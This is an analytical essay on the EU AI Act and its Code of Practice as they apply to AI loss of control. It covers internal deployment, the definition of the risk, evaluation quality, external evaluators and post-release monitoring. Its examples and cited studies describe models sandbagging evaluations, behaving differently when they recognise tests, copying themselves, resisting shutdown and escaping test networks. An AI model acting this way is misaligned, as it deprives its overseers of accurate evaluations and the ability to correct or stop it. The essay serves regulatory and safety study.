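Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. The paper also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies use some of these models to help develop the next generation. A model doing this work may have access to the company's code, computers and perhaps safety controls, so people could lose control of it before it is released.

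The Act is ambiguous about whether it covers models that developers use only internally. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from "development" as well as from release and use. Recital 114 expects measures over the model's entire lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. Signatories of the Code promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the Code's definition of "use" includes their own use. But under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, the same provision also mentions "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but it does not mention this for models.

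These provisions fit together reasonably well if a developer intends to release its model. The duties then start with training, and the developer cannot ignore the risks of using the model internally for six months before release. The provisions are harder to apply to a model that the developer keeps to itself, either permanently or because it has not decided what to do with it.

#### The case against coverage

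Pistillo leans towards including such models but sets out the argument for excluding them. Parliament and the Council wrote "putting into service" into the rule for systems but not the rule for models, presumably on purpose. The exception for research, development and prototyping in the definition of a general-purpose model also supports exclusion. According to recital 97, the duties apply "once" a model is on the market.

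Another sentence of recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, is probably the best evidence for this side. Under it, the duties should "in any case" not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

#### The case for coverage

Pistillo's main argument also comes from recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. To write software or run experiments, a model needs an interface, tools and permissions, and together these make it a system. Nearly every serious internal use would therefore bring the model under the Act.

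He adds that one could read "placing on the market" broadly, as making a model available for any business use, including the developer's own. The EU's regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity similarly. But he admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing a model on the market and putting it into service. He also objects that exclusion would leave the Act covering internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

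The argument about systems is plausible, but it rests on a recital, and recitals cannot override the articles of an EU law. Pistillo relies on this principle himself when he rejects a broad research exemption based on recital 109. A recital can still help interpret an unclear article, and "placing on the market" is arguably unclear when a company supplies a model to its own staff. But anyone who uses recital 97 this way also has to accept its sentence about purely internal processes.

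The Commission has taken a middle position. Its list of ways to place a model on the market includes internal use, but only if that use is "essential" for supplying outsiders with a product or service, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example to support the broad reading but omits the two conditions, which exclude some internal use.

Much then depends on whether AI research is "essential" for a product. If an internal model writes the training code for the next commercial model, the commercial model seems to depend on it. A developer could answer that its engineers would have written the code without the internal model, only more slowly, and that the exception would cover little if all research were essential. Both readings are reasonable, and Pistillo himself calls the whole matter an open question.

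#### Research and location

A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Pistillo considers this exemption narrow, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He borrows the distinction between the two kinds of research from EU chemicals law, which separates small-scale work under controlled conditions from research that improves a product or a production process. By that standard, a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient would not.

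He concedes that the comparison has limits. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. Even under that interpretation, a developer would have to show that research was the model's only purpose, which would be difficult if its lawyers and sales staff used the same model.

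Even if internal use counts, it must have some link to the EU. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's staff using the system or its output in the EU would be enough. But the provision on output, Article 2(1)(c), concerns AI systems and would not on its own trigger the duties in Article 55. A developer could probably avoid such a link by keeping the model away from its European offices.

The Commission's broad concept of a model provides a simpler argument for covering internal use, at least for companies that already sell in the EU. If everything a developer builds from one main training run is the same model, then the duties that apply to the version on the market also apply to unreleased versions. This would bring a good deal of internal use under the rules, but it would not cover a model from a new training run, whose abilities the developer knows least about.

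Coverage would also give the AI Office little information at this stage. The developer need only submit the detailed Model Report before release, and until then the Office has only the notification and the company's general Framework. The report must describe how the developer has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, but the developer may have been doing so for months before submitting it.

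### Whether the rules reach far enough

The rules cover models on the EU market broadly enough, with some reservations about small models and modifications that use little compute. They apply to foreign and domestic developers alike, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. It is uncertain at best whether the rules cover models used only inside the company that developed them. Due diligence leaves little room for exemptions unrelated to risk, and whether a developer sells a model in Europe has little to do with whether it can keep control of that model.

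This weakness is less serious for the EU, which mostly imports the leading models, but it would be a major gap for the United States or China, where developers train the models and use them internally. A state in that position could adopt the EU's threshold and designation power, but it would have to apply them from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans a release. This is not hard to put into law. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

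## Question two, first part: what counts as loss of control

A state can hardly require its developers to look for loss of control without telling them what it is. The EU's definition is in Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the drafters add eight things from which such risks may emerge:

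- misalignment with human intent or values: the model pursues something other than what people want from it
- self-reasoning: it can reason about itself and its surroundings, and may notice that someone is testing it
- self-replication: it makes copies of itself
- self-improvement: it makes itself more capable
- deception: it leads people to believe things that are false
- resistance to goal modification: it works against attempts to change what it pursues
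- power-seeking: it gathers resources or access beyond what its task needs
- creating or improving AI models or systems autonomously.

### The three abilities

Directing a model means getting it to do what people ask and not do what they forbid. Modifying it includes retraining it, and shutting it down means stopping every running copy. The definition joins these three verbs with "or", so losing any one of the abilities is enough. A model that follows every ordinary instruction but resists retraining therefore meets the definition.

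Without the word "reliably" in the definition, a developer could claim to be in control as long as the off switch usually worked. If a model ignores one stop command in a thousand, a company that sends 10,000 a day to the copies it runs will see about ten fail. The definition sets no limit on failures, so the developer is the first to judge how many are too many.

The definition also refers to "humans" and not to the developer. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own servers, the developer loses control of it, but humans may still control it. The Code deals with theft in its commitment on security. Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. Each user can switch off one copy, but nobody can switch off or correct all of them. Read literally, the definition might cover every such release, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended. They list release strategies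 among the sources of risk, which seems a better place to address the problem.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of sources of systemic risk, divided into three types. The list applies to all systemic risks, but many of its entries are relevant to loss of control.

| Type | Meaning | Entries that bear on control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14 entries) | What the model can do | Operating autonomously, planning far ahead, reasoning about itself, evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself, automating AI research, using tools |
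| Propensities (10 entries) | What the model tends to do | Misalignment with human intent or values, harmful resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, colluding with other models, disregard for the law |
| Affordances and other sources (13 entries) | What its set-up and surroundings allow | Access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the level of human oversight, release strategy, weak security, interactions with other AI systems |

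The division helps because a model usually needs some of each to be dangerous. A model may be able to copy itself but have no tendency to do so, or it may have both the ability and the tendency but no network connection. Developers can often change affordances fastest, since cutting off internet access takes much less time than retraining a model.

The eight origins named in the definition are all capabilities or propensities (deception is both), and none is an affordance. A developer that worked only from the definition might therefore study the model closely but neglect what it is connected to. The Code guards against this. Signatories must analyse the sources in Appendix 1.3 when they look for further systemic risks, and under one of the recitals they should consider the software and computing resources around the model as far as these are foreseeable.

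### From recital 110 to the final text

The Act contains the idea of loss of control but doesn't use the phrase. Recital 110 lists risks that international approaches to AI had already identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, as a separate item, models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code's drafters combined the two under loss of control. The list appears only in a recital, but it still makes it difficult to argue that the drafters went beyond what Parliament and the Council had in mind.

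The second draft of the Code called the risk "loss of human oversight". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found the original label clearer. It defined the risk as the "inability to oversee and control" autonomous models, where this may lead to large-scale threats to safety or security or to other systemic risks.

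The final text is shorter and mostly better. It replaces "oversee and control" with three abilities that can be checked separately. The definition no longer applies only to autonomous models and no longer includes its own severity test. The drafters added power-seeking to the origins of the risk and removed evasion of human oversight, which Appendix 1.3 still lists as a capability.

They also removed a sentence saying that loss of control could result from technical failures, intentional modifications or attempts to bypass safeguards. The final wording is slightly less clear as a result, because it only implies that people may cause loss of control deliberately. "Losing" is also slightly narrower than "inability", because nobody can lose control of a model that was uncontrollable from the start. A developer would be unwise to rely on that distinction, since signatories have agreed to interpret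 the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

### A risk that signatories cannot rule out in advance

Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that the Code calls "specified". The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify other systemic risks, a signatory lists possible risks, studies their nature and sources, and drops those it decides are not systemic. It cannot drop the specified risks this way. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call them a mandatory floor.

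A signatory must therefore carry out the full assessment for loss of control on every covered model. It must also define measurable risk tiers for loss of control, whereas for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If it concludes that the risk is very low, the Code's principle of proportionality allows less detailed scrutiny, but the signatory still cannot skip the assessment.

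The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by Bengio, finds that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the potential severity of loss of control. This disagreement makes compulsory assessment valuable. If each developer could decide whether the risk was worth assessing, those least worried would do the least work, whether or not they were right. Under the duty of prevention, a state must not disregard plausible indications of risk, and compulsory assessment puts that duty into practice at the company level.

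*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code, found that no company's voluntary safety framework comprehensively addressed all four risks the Code specifies. Meta's omitted loss of control entirely. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has not committed to assessing those risks. However, the think tank CSET (2025) expects the Code to show how much depth regulators want from companies that comply in another way.

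Hacker and colleagues object that the list of four risks sidelines fundamental rights, including protection against large-scale discrimination. They report that large US companies and people concerned with existential risk both pressed for an emphasis on AI safety. This is a fair criticism of what the drafters left out, but it is no reason to remove loss of control from the list.

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, yet a much weaker model could also ignore a stop command. In the same paper, Hacker and colleagues argue that a risk need only be significantly higher in the most advanced models, not exclusive to them. Their example is chemical and biological weapons, but the reasoning applies equally well to loss of control.

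### Narrower definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" much more narrowly than the Code. It limits the term to scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

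If a model ignores shutdown commands for an hour until engineers cut the power, people have lost control of it under the Code's definition but not under the Report's. The definitions probably differ because the texts have different purposes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the Report's definition for emergency planning because catastrophes need a different response from lesser failures. The Code's broader definition is more useful for prevention, because a developer should want to investigate the hour-long failure before a more capable model repeats it and nobody can cut the power.

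A broad definition can also include trivial cases, though. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically a case of loss of control. If developers reported every such lapse under the same name as a catastrophe, governments might stop paying attention. The drafters of the EU rules have removed the severity test from the definition of loss of control itself, so only the general definition of systemic risk now filters out trivial cases.

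The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines loss of control in its *Q&A* (2026) as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. According to *Signals in the Noise*, the institute combines this definition with warning levels from 0 to 5. A similar scale would complement the Code's definition by distinguishing a misbehaving chatbot from a model that nobody can stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition and on criteria for detecting such incidents. They have not yet done so, and a state that adopts the Code's wording should expect other governments to use the term differently.

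### Risk sources or prohibited conduct

Proposals for "red lines" in AI would ban models outright from copying themselves, improving themselves without permission or deceiving the people who oversee them. The Code lists all three as sources of risk but does not ban them. A model that can do these things may still be built and released if the signatory judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria.

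Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, including, with many exceptions, real-time biometric surveillance by police in public places. The rules on loss of control contain no such bans, which mainly disadvantages outsiders. If there were a ban on models copying themselves, and a model copied itself onto servers in a neighbouring country, that country could point to a clear breach. Under the Code, it would have to show that the developer had assessed or mitigated the risk badly, and most of the documents that could prove this are confidential.

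The Code's approach avoids several problems that bans would create. The Code's third draft notes that many of the listed capabilities are also important for beneficial uses, and that a model can have them without posing a systemic risk. A broad ban on self-improvement would cover a model that writes training code for its successor, because that model is helping to improve AI. A ban only on self-improvement "without permission" would hardly restrain the developer if the developer gives the permission.

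A ban on deception by models could backfire. Developers discover deception by looking for it, so penalising every discovery would give them a reason to look less hard.

The third draft of the Code came closest to a prohibition. It gave an example of a risk tier that no model should reach, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden vulnerabilities. The draft stressed that the example only illustrated the structure of a tier and implied no endorsement, and the corresponding measure in the final Code contains nothing similar.

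One narrow ban would probably be worth adding. A developer could be liable if its model copies itself, without anyone's authorisation, to computers outside the developer's control. This has no obvious legitimate use, and investigators could often establish the facts from server logs. For self-improvement and deception, a duty to assess and mitigate the risks seems better than a ban.

### Four invented cases

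A researcher tells a model to copy itself to a second server in a closed test network and start the copy. The model does so, and the researcher later deletes both copies. Nobody has lost control, because people directed the model and shut it down. However, the test has shown that the model can replicate itself, and the developer must take that into account in its assessment. A ban on all self-replication would have outlawed this experiment, which is a good way to learn about the danger. The Code's glossary has a similar problem, because it defines the exfiltration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to include any transfer from secure storage "by the model itself". If the second server is outside secure storage, the definition appears to apply even though the researcher gave the order.

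A different model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test but 85% of similar tasks when it has no sign that anyone is testing it. At that point, its developer can still retrain it and switch it off. But the testers told it to do its best and it did not, so they could not reliably direct it. At the very least, the case involves two of the listed origins, self-reasoning and deception. The third draft's glossary listed detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it as an example of deception. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not apply, since the model is still under human control. That is a good reason to prefer the Code's definition for pre-release assessments, because a developer that misjudges a model's abilities will also misjudge the safeguards it needs.

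The next model obeys every command. A hospital uses it to schedule operations, dispense drugs and monitor patients, and no longer has the staff and software that used to do this. The director can switch the model off at any time, but would then have to close the hospital for two weeks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, which describes the hospital fairly well. The Code's definition fits less well, because the model can still be shut down and none of the eight origins concerns dependence. One could argue that the ability to shut it down isn't reliable if nobody dares to use it. Appendix 1.3 also mentions access to critical infrastructure, so a careful developer would include such dependence in its scenarios.

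But the developer may not know that the hospital has no fallback. The hospital is in a much better position to keep one, and rules for developers cannot easily make it do so. A state that wants to prevent this kind of loss of control also needs rules for the operators of essential services.

### Harm outside the EU

In the last case, a developer sells the same model in Europe and South America. A South American water company connects the model to its pumps. The model stops responding to the operators, and two cities have no water for a week. No European company or resident suffers harm.

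The operators have clearly lost the ability to direct the model, and Appendix 1.4 contains no geographical limit. But the Act sets one by tying systemic risk to the Union market and having developers assess it "at Union level". The Code repeats the market condition in Appendix 1.2, and signatories have agreed to interpret its list of risks in light of the Act's definition when in doubt. A developer could therefore argue that such a failure is outside the rules.

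In practice, the rules would often protect the two cities anyway. The developer has to assess the model before release, and a model that can ignore operators in South America can presumably ignore them in Lyon. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost, so whatever a developer trains into the model for the EU also reaches its other customers. A large enough disaster abroad would also affect the Union market through trade, and Article 3(65) does not require the first victims to be in the EU.

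Three weaknesses remain. A developer may offer a version of its model only outside the EU. It may also apply some safeguards only in certain regions, such as monitoring the model's output or restricting access to vetted users, since these are not part of the trained model. And it may leave foreign victims out of its estimate of severity. If a developer expects that a failure could kill 2,000 people in the EU and 50,000 elsewhere, it could count only the 2,000 and accept a risk that it would otherwise have to reject.

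Another criticism of the market condition, from Hacker and colleagues, is that harms such as discrimination and environmental damage do not easily translate into market effects. They point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but no such condition. The EU could therefore have omitted it from the AI Act. Omitting it would not by itself help the two South American cities, because under the Digital Services Act platforms also assess systemic risks "in the Union".

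This limit is a serious defect in a standard meant to prevent harm across borders. A state that copied it and substituted its own market for the EU's would exclude its neighbours from the assessment, even though it owes them a duty to prevent harm. A short amendment would fix this by requiring developers to count significant harm to people, property or the environment in any country.

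## Question two, second part: how the risk is measured

The International Court of Justice left open what a risk assessment must contain, but the Code is fairly specific.

### From scenario to estimate

Measure 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk. The signatory decides how many to write and in what detail. Commitment 3 then requires the following work on each risk:

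- **Background information (Measure 3.1):** the signatory gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, for example from research, past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews.
- **Model evaluations (3.2):** it tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody predicted.
- **Risk modelling (3.3):** it traces the pathways from the model to the harm, building on the scenarios.
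- **Risk estimation (3.4):** it estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
- **Monitoring (3.5):** it keeps gathering evidence once the model is on the market.

The risk modelling and estimation in the Code went beyond what developers were doing when it was published. According to AI Frontiers, developers typically compared test results with a capability threshold and did not estimate the risk itself. A capability score measures what a model can do, which is not enough for a government that needs to know what is likely to happen once thousands of companies use the model.

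The Code lets developers give the estimate as a number, a label such as "moderate", or a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Some freedom is reasonable because there is little data on loss of control. But one developer may write "unlikely" and mean one in ten, while another means one in ten thousand. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes a similar problem with biological risks, where developers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that their evaluations are hard to compare. The same measures apply to loss of control, so the problem is probably at least as large there.

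The Model Report partly makes up for this by letting the AI Office check the tests, even where the developer estimates the risk only in words. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

### Quality rules for the tests

Appendix 3 sets quality rules for the evaluations in the full assessment. They do not apply to the lighter checks that developers run at intervals during training. Evaluations must have:

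- internal validity: the results are accurate for the test setting, which requires enough runs and no test answers in the training data
- external validity: the results are a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- reproducibility: other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

External validity is the hardest of these to achieve for loss of control, because nobody can safely test whether a model would escape by giving it a real chance to do so.

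Developers must also bring out the model's full abilities during testing, a process the Code calls elicitation. They must minimise the risk that they underestimate the model and the risk that it deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model, and test it in conditions like those of its expected use, with equivalent tools.

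Matching misusers' skill when testing a model does little to measure the risk in many loss-of-control scenarios, because they involve no human attacker. Testing under realistic conditions matters more, because a model that behaves well without network access may behave differently in a product that has it.

Evaluators need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field, and adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example for most risks and methods.

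Those four weeks cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing their faults, running them and analysing the results. That seems adequate for a proven test but short for a new one. The figure is also only indicative, so a developer racing a competitor could argue that its methods need less time.

### External evaluators

Developers must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. An independent evaluator has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its own conclusions. The Code does not specify how much a developer may pay an evaluator before the evaluator becomes financially dependent, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer would presumably not qualify.

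Under one of the two exceptions, a developer needs no external evaluators if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help more of them enter the field.

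The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. A model qualifies only if its developer foresees no materially different risk scenario for it, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk), and it has no known differences that could make it materially more dangerous. This spares developers from commissioning outside tests of every minor version, which would waste the time of the few people who can do them.

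However, outside evaluators may never have tested the reference model. Any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Benchmarks also mainly measure capabilities, so two models with equal scores may differ in how readily they resist correction, and the developer will not know unless it tests for this.

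Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new model scores two points more than the last, and each time the developer judges the increase immaterial. If the developer may always use the latest model as the reference, the fifth successor is ten points above the original and no outsider has tested any of the five successors. The text does not clearly rule this out. A state that adopts the exception should require an external test after a set period or total increase.

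The AI Office is still working out who should do this testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Commission seeks expert input on "embedded" evaluations in its *Call for participants*.

Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Withholding the model from AISI would not in itself breach the Code, which lets developers choose any qualified, independent evaluators.

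The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also tests models, but it has received them late. According to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA gained access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch and to Anthropic's Mythos 5 only in September 2026, months after its announcement. Tests this late can lead to corrections but cannot inform the decision to release a model. It is unclear whether a cybersecurity agency would test for loss of control.

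### Monitoring after release

Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor each model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. If they run products built on the model, they must monitor it there too. The Code lists eleven example methods that they must take into account, including user feedback, rewards for finding faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

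Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The protection against retaliation is valuable because an evaluator who fears a lawsuit or a blocked account has good reason to keep quiet.

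In July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use fits into this monitoring at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Office and the Code's signatories discuss how to apply the Code. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, the Office thinks evidence from actual use should supplement testing before release, not replace it. Such evidence feeds into several stages of the risk assessment.

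Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, concludes that a developer that tests only once no longer meets the Commission's expectations. That is correct, but testing only once was already insufficient under Measure 3.5, so the Office seems to have clarified an existing duty rather than created a new one. The Office later asked about external evaluations and monitoring after release in its first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

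Evidence from use is especially helpful for assessing loss of control, because a model is less likely to treat real work as a test. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has occurred, and it is difficult for models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Code also defines this monitoring as starting with release, so it does not cover earlier internal use.

Monitoring also supports forecasts. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and use their best efforts to gather relevant evidence. The taskforce discussed such forecasts at its third meeting, according to the CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

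### One scenario through all the steps

Suppose a developer wants to sell an agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to maintain customers' servers. The developer writes a scenario in which the agent has started copies of itself to finish a job faster. When the customer tells the agent to stop, the original stops but the copies carry on. If the customer runs a hospital or a payment service, the copies could disrupt it before anyone finds them all. The numbers below are invented.

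For background, the developer studies past incidents with agents and asks customers what permissions they would give this one. It expects customers to run 200,000 jobs a year in which the agent is allowed to start new servers, with one in fifty of those jobs done for an essential service.

It then tests the model. In a sealed network, testers ask the model to start a copy of itself, and the model succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, so it has the ability. To study its tendencies, they run 1,000 simulated jobs in which nobody asks for copies, and the model starts none. They also test an alarm that should detect and stop unauthorised copies, and it catches 95 out of 100.

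After the 1,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the probability of the model starting unauthorised copies in each job is below about 0.3%. If that probability is p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 1,000 runs, 3/n is 0.3%.

For the risk model, the developer multiplies the number of jobs by this upper limit, by the 5% of copies that the alarm misses, and by the share of jobs for essential services:

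200,000 × 0.003 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.6 incidents per year

Even after a perfect test result, the developer cannot rule out a rate of three serious incidents every five years. If incidents occur independently, the probability of at least one in a year could be as high as 45%. The developer would need 60,000 clean runs to reduce the upper limit on the rate to one incident in a hundred years through testing alone.

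For severity, the developer estimates damage of €20 million to €100 million per incident. An honest entry in the Code's quantitative format would be "0–45%" and "€20–100 million". The wide range shows how little the test has established. The Code also allows the developer to write "unlikely" and "high" on the same evidence, which would not show the reader how uncertain the result is.

After release, customers run about 550 such jobs a day, so within two days they have run more jobs than the testers did. If the developer finds no unauthorised copies in the first month, the upper limit falls to about a sixteenth of its earlier value, provided the alarm works as well in practice as in the tests. If the developer does find some, it may have to repeat the full assessment.

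The calculation assumes that the developer has thought of the right scenario and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Open-ended testing can help the developer choose the scenario, but there is now good evidence that models can behave differently in tests than in use.

### Whether the science is good enough

Many ready-made tests do not cover loss of control. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities in the EU rules. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or the autonomous development of AI.

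Other tests for these abilities do exist. Specialists usually give a model tasks in a closed environment, because question sets are a poor way to find out whether it can copy itself. But the gap in common benchmarks matters for the exemption for similarly safe models, which depends on light-weight benchmarks. If those benchmarks do not measure loss of control, equal scores are no evidence of equal safety. The exemption does require "relevant" benchmarks, so a careful AI Office could reject a comparison based on common ones.

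#### Abilities

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests four parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another computer and staying in operation there. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

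These results show that researchers can measure at least one of the dangerous abilities, and that it has grown fast. They do not show that a model could escape in 60% of attempts, because the tasks are simplified parts of a longer process in which a single failed step can end the whole attempt. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The tests also instruct the model to do the tasks, so they do not show whether it would do them unasked.

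Measurement has become difficult for longer tasks. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is one of the more relevant measures because loss-of-control scenarios often depend on long unsupervised work. But in June 2026 METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer had set a risk tier between the highest and the lowest, nobody could have determined whether the model had reached it.

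Long tasks are also expensive to prepare, because testers have to pay people to do them to find out how long they take. If three people each attempt 100 tasks of 80 hours, they work 24,000 hours, or about twelve years for one full-time employee. No developer can do this in 20 business days, so the tests have to be ready before the model exists.

#### Behaviour in tests and in use

Sandbagging and other deception may distort even a well-designed test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming, then tested them in situations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3.

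However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested than if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests. The study shows that awareness of testing affects these models' behaviour, but it does not measure how large the effect is in other models or in real use.

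Suppose the agent in the server example recognised 800 of the 1,000 simulated jobs as tests and would never have misbehaved in them. Only the other 200 runs would then be informative, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% per job, or from 0.6 to 3 incidents a year. More runs of the same test would help only a little. The developer would need more realistic tests or a way to detect when the model recognises a test.

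Researchers often try to assess this risk by reading the model's chain of thought, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model's reasoning became harder to monitor. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI released the model anyway, treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability.

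That decision makes the assessment partly circular. One reason to read a model's reasoning is to check whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine, and that check is weaker if the main safeguard is the model's alignment. OpenAI may have other evidence that the model is aligned. The Code at least ensures that the AI Office learns of such a change, because it lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of what belongs in the Model Report.

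More realistic tests could cause the loss of control they are meant to test for. Punto Informatico reports that four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software for programmers. Testers need realistic tools and connections for their results to apply outside the test, but they also need to isolate the model for safety. The Code requires isolated environments and security measures for evaluations, but a state could go further and have someone independent check the isolation before testers run the most dangerous experiments.

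### What a duty to use the state of the art is worth

Almost every step of the assessment refers to the state of the art, so if the best available test cannot show whether a model hides its intentions, a developer can run that test, fulfil its duty and still know very little.

Martino Lena adds that better science would not solve the whole problem, because someone still has to decide when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. At present, developers make those decisions. In some capability tests, for example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is the cautious choice because it avoids mistaking unwillingness for inability, but another developer could choose differently and report a lower score for the same behaviour. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers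 make such choices, and that developers disclose each decision.

This would be a useful addition and would not require the Office to prescribe the answers. It would also make developers easier to compare, which is difficult now. But disclosure alone does not ensure that a test is good.

One reply to this criticism is that the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. A fixed list of tests from 2023 would probably not have covered models that recognise when they are being tested. Under the Code, developers must adopt better methods as they appear, and a material improvement in evaluation methods can require them to update the Model Report for a model already on the market. Developers also cannot keep the standard low by all doing equally little, because the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice.

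This is a good argument against fixed lists, but it is less reassuring about safety. The duty becomes stricter in absolute terms only if testing methods improve, and it protects people better only if those methods improve at least as fast as models become harder to test. The incompatible time horizons and GPT-6 Astra's less legible reasoning suggest that we cannot count on testing methods to keep up.

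The safety margin in Measure 4.1 is therefore at least as important as the reference to the state of the art. Developers must leave a margin for the limits of their tests, including the possibility that they have underestimated the model. They should be more cautious when the science is weak, although they set the margin themselves. This works only if they disclose what their tests could not rule out. The Code requires the Model Report to include details of the margin, but a developer can still give its overall risk estimate in a single word.

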